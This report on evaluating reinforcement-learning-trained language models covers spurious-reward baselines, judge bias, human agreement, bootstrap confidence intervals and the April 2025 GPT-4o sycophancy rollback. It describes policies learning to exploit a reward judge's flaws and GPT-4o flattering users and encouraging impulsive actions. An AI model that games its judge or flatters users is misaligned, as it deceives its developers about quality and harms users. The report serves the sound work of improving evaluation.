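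With Rubric-ARROW as the scorer, GRPO and DPO reached the same IFEval score. GRPO's AlpacaEval win rate was 1.8 points higher before length control and 3.6 points higher after it. On the average used for the GRPO policies, DPO would score 64.0, so it achieved about 85% of GRPO's gain. A developer with an expensive judge could reasonably stop at DPO. The Skywork results don't allow the same comparison because Viswanathan and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model for the DPO policy, whereas Jiang and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter one among their own reward models.

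Jiang and colleagues tested best-of-n selection on 100 prompts from WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. When the Skywork model chose the response, quality began to fall beyond eight samples, while Rubric-ARROW's choices stayed close to the best available. They didn't compare best-of-n with the trained policies, so the results don't show how much GRPO improves on selecting from the starting model's responses.

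### Random and format-only rewards

One baseline is a reward that contains no information about which responses are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with weaker or meaningless ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

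| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A 21-point gain would look like strong evidence for a new reward if it were reported without the other rows. The gains from rewards other than the correct one mostly didn't carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with the correct reward, and several Llama models gained nothing from meaningless ones. The gains from these other rewards were also smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. There, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the others changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

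#### Why the scores rose

Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its solution without running it. Before training, 65% of responses did this, and those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with meaningless rewards raised the share to about 90% or more. This shift can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a policy that always wrote code would have scored only 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points.

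They attribute the spread of the habit to GRPO's clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before clipping stops the update, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random updates could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar drift in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions. GRPO moved towards the action that was already more likely, whereas a standard policy gradient didn't.

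In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They derive an upper limit on the clipping effect and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful, although clipping does make responses less varied. They also find gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes.

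Memorisation of test problems is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's training data included common mathematics benchmarks. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise concludes that training with meaningless rewards activates memorised answers in Qwen models.

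In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards even on synthetic problems that no model could have memorised. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from before the start of its final pretraining stage and one from after, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. With responses written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With responses written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. The gain therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the responses and rewards.

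Even these averages can mislead, because a single run can account for nearly all of the gain. In the group of 16 runs that gained 4.5 points on average, the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, so the other 15 must have improved by less than half a point on average. Reporting only the best run would suggest a dramatic improvement, though most researchers who ran the experiment once would see almost none.

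The cause is still disputed, but a developer can run the control without settling it. The control should use several random seeds and the same starting model as the main run, since another model may respond differently. At least one test should be newer than the model's training data. Repeating the main comparison on a second model family would also show whether the method depends on traits specific to one family.

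These experiments used pass-or-fail rewards for mathematics. For a judge or scalar model, a developer can shuffle the scores within each group as a baseline, which keeps the size of the advantages but removes any connection with quality. A reward for length alone can serve the same purpose as the format-only reward. If it produces most of the gain on a chat benchmark, the benchmark probably rewards length too.

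### A separate judge, checked against people

A judge that supplied the training reward shouldn't also compare the policy with baselines trained on other scorers, because only the policy could have learned to exploit that judge's flaws. Suppose two policies are equally good, but on 10% of prompts one of them uses a phrase that makes the judge always prefer its response. The judge will give that policy a 55% win rate, when the true rate is 50%.

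A panel of judges from different developers can reveal whether a judge favours models from its own family. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original language models' outputs are, removes one judge at a time from its panel and ranks the models again. If a model's rank falls when the judge from its own family is removed, that judge may have been favouring it. Using different instructions also matters, because judges that didn't see the training rubric reversed the verdict on one of the medical policies trained by Mahmoud and colleagues.

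The remaining check is against people. *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build browser games, compared its automated judge with human players on 241 requirements. They agreed on only 61.8%. People considered 75.9% of the requirements met and the judge 46.9%, so two independent raters with these rates would agree 48.4% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.618-0.484}{1-0.484}\approx0.26$$

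A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Only one person rated each game, so some of the disagreement may be human error. A judge that is equally strict with every model could still rank them correctly, but its pass rates would be too low.

Reflection had a much better result with the automated arena it used to evaluate Beam. To build the arena's judge, the company tried many versions of the instructions and kept the one that agreed best with human labels. The judge then compared each candidate model's responses with those of six other models, from weak to strong, on 455 open-ended prompts. A Bradley–Terry model converted the results into Elo ratings, with GLM-5.2 fixed at 1,000. Beam reached about 1,044. A lead of $D$ points predicts a win rate of

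$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

or about 56% for Beam. Reflection's exact prediction of 56.5% is the one that human raters nearly matched, at 56.3%.

A match within 0.2 points is partly luck, since with 455 human comparisons, for example, the margin of error would be about 4.6 points. The result rules out a large bias in favour of Beam against this opponent, but similar win rates don't show that the judge and the raters agreed on individual prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The reward model used in training relied on the same nine attributes and was calibrated to human labels, so the arena wasn't fully independent of the reward, and the human ratings are the stronger evidence. A developer should check both the overall win rate and the agreement on individual pairs.

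### The paired bootstrap and what it misses

Two policies' scores can also differ by chance because a test contains only some of the prompts that users might send. Reflection estimates this uncertainty with a *paired bootstrap*. A program randomly draws as many tasks as the test contains, with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It keeps both models' results for each task together and calculates the difference in their scores. Reflection repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the company treats the difference as statistically significant.

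Comparing the policies task by task gives a narrower confidence interval, because both tend to do well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones. Suppose policy A passes 60% of 400 tasks and policy B passes 55%. On 10% of the tasks only A passes, on 5% only B passes, and on the rest they have the same result. The paired interval for A's lead runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points. If the scores are treated as coming from separate sets of tasks, the interval runs from −1.8 to 11.8, which includes zero.

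If each model answers a task several times, the analysis must also group those attempts by task. Ten answers to one prompt give little information about the model's performance on other prompts, so counting them as ten independent tasks would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Reflection notes that the bootstrap doesn't capture variation between training runs. Suppose that each policy's score in the example varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The interval for the difference between the two training methods is then about −1.7 to 11.7. Because this interval includes zero, the evidence would no longer establish that A's training method is better, though it would still favour this particular copy of policy A. Repeating the training can fix this problem, which remains however many tasks the policies are tested on.

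The bootstrap interval also doesn't account for systematic grading errors. If a judge favours long responses, it will do so in every resampled test. The interval also leaves out the effect of how a developer combines benchmarks. Reflection rescales each score so that a weaker reference model gets 0 and a stronger one gets 1, then averages within and across categories. A 4-point gain counts as 0.2 if the references scored 60 and 80, but as 0.4 if they scored 60 and 70. The bootstrap treats these references as fixed.

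### When the evaluations looked good: GPT-4o

A model can pass its evaluations and still be worse for users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

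The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

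OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B tests of the new model generally looked good. The A/B tests gave the model to a small number of users and tracked measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses and usage. Thumbs-up ratings were part of both the reward and the evaluation, so a policy that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on both. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

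Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

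OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and publish the known limitations of each update. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the model's sycophancy with that of the same model trained without the new feedback reward, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused. That comparison would have been the most informative baseline.
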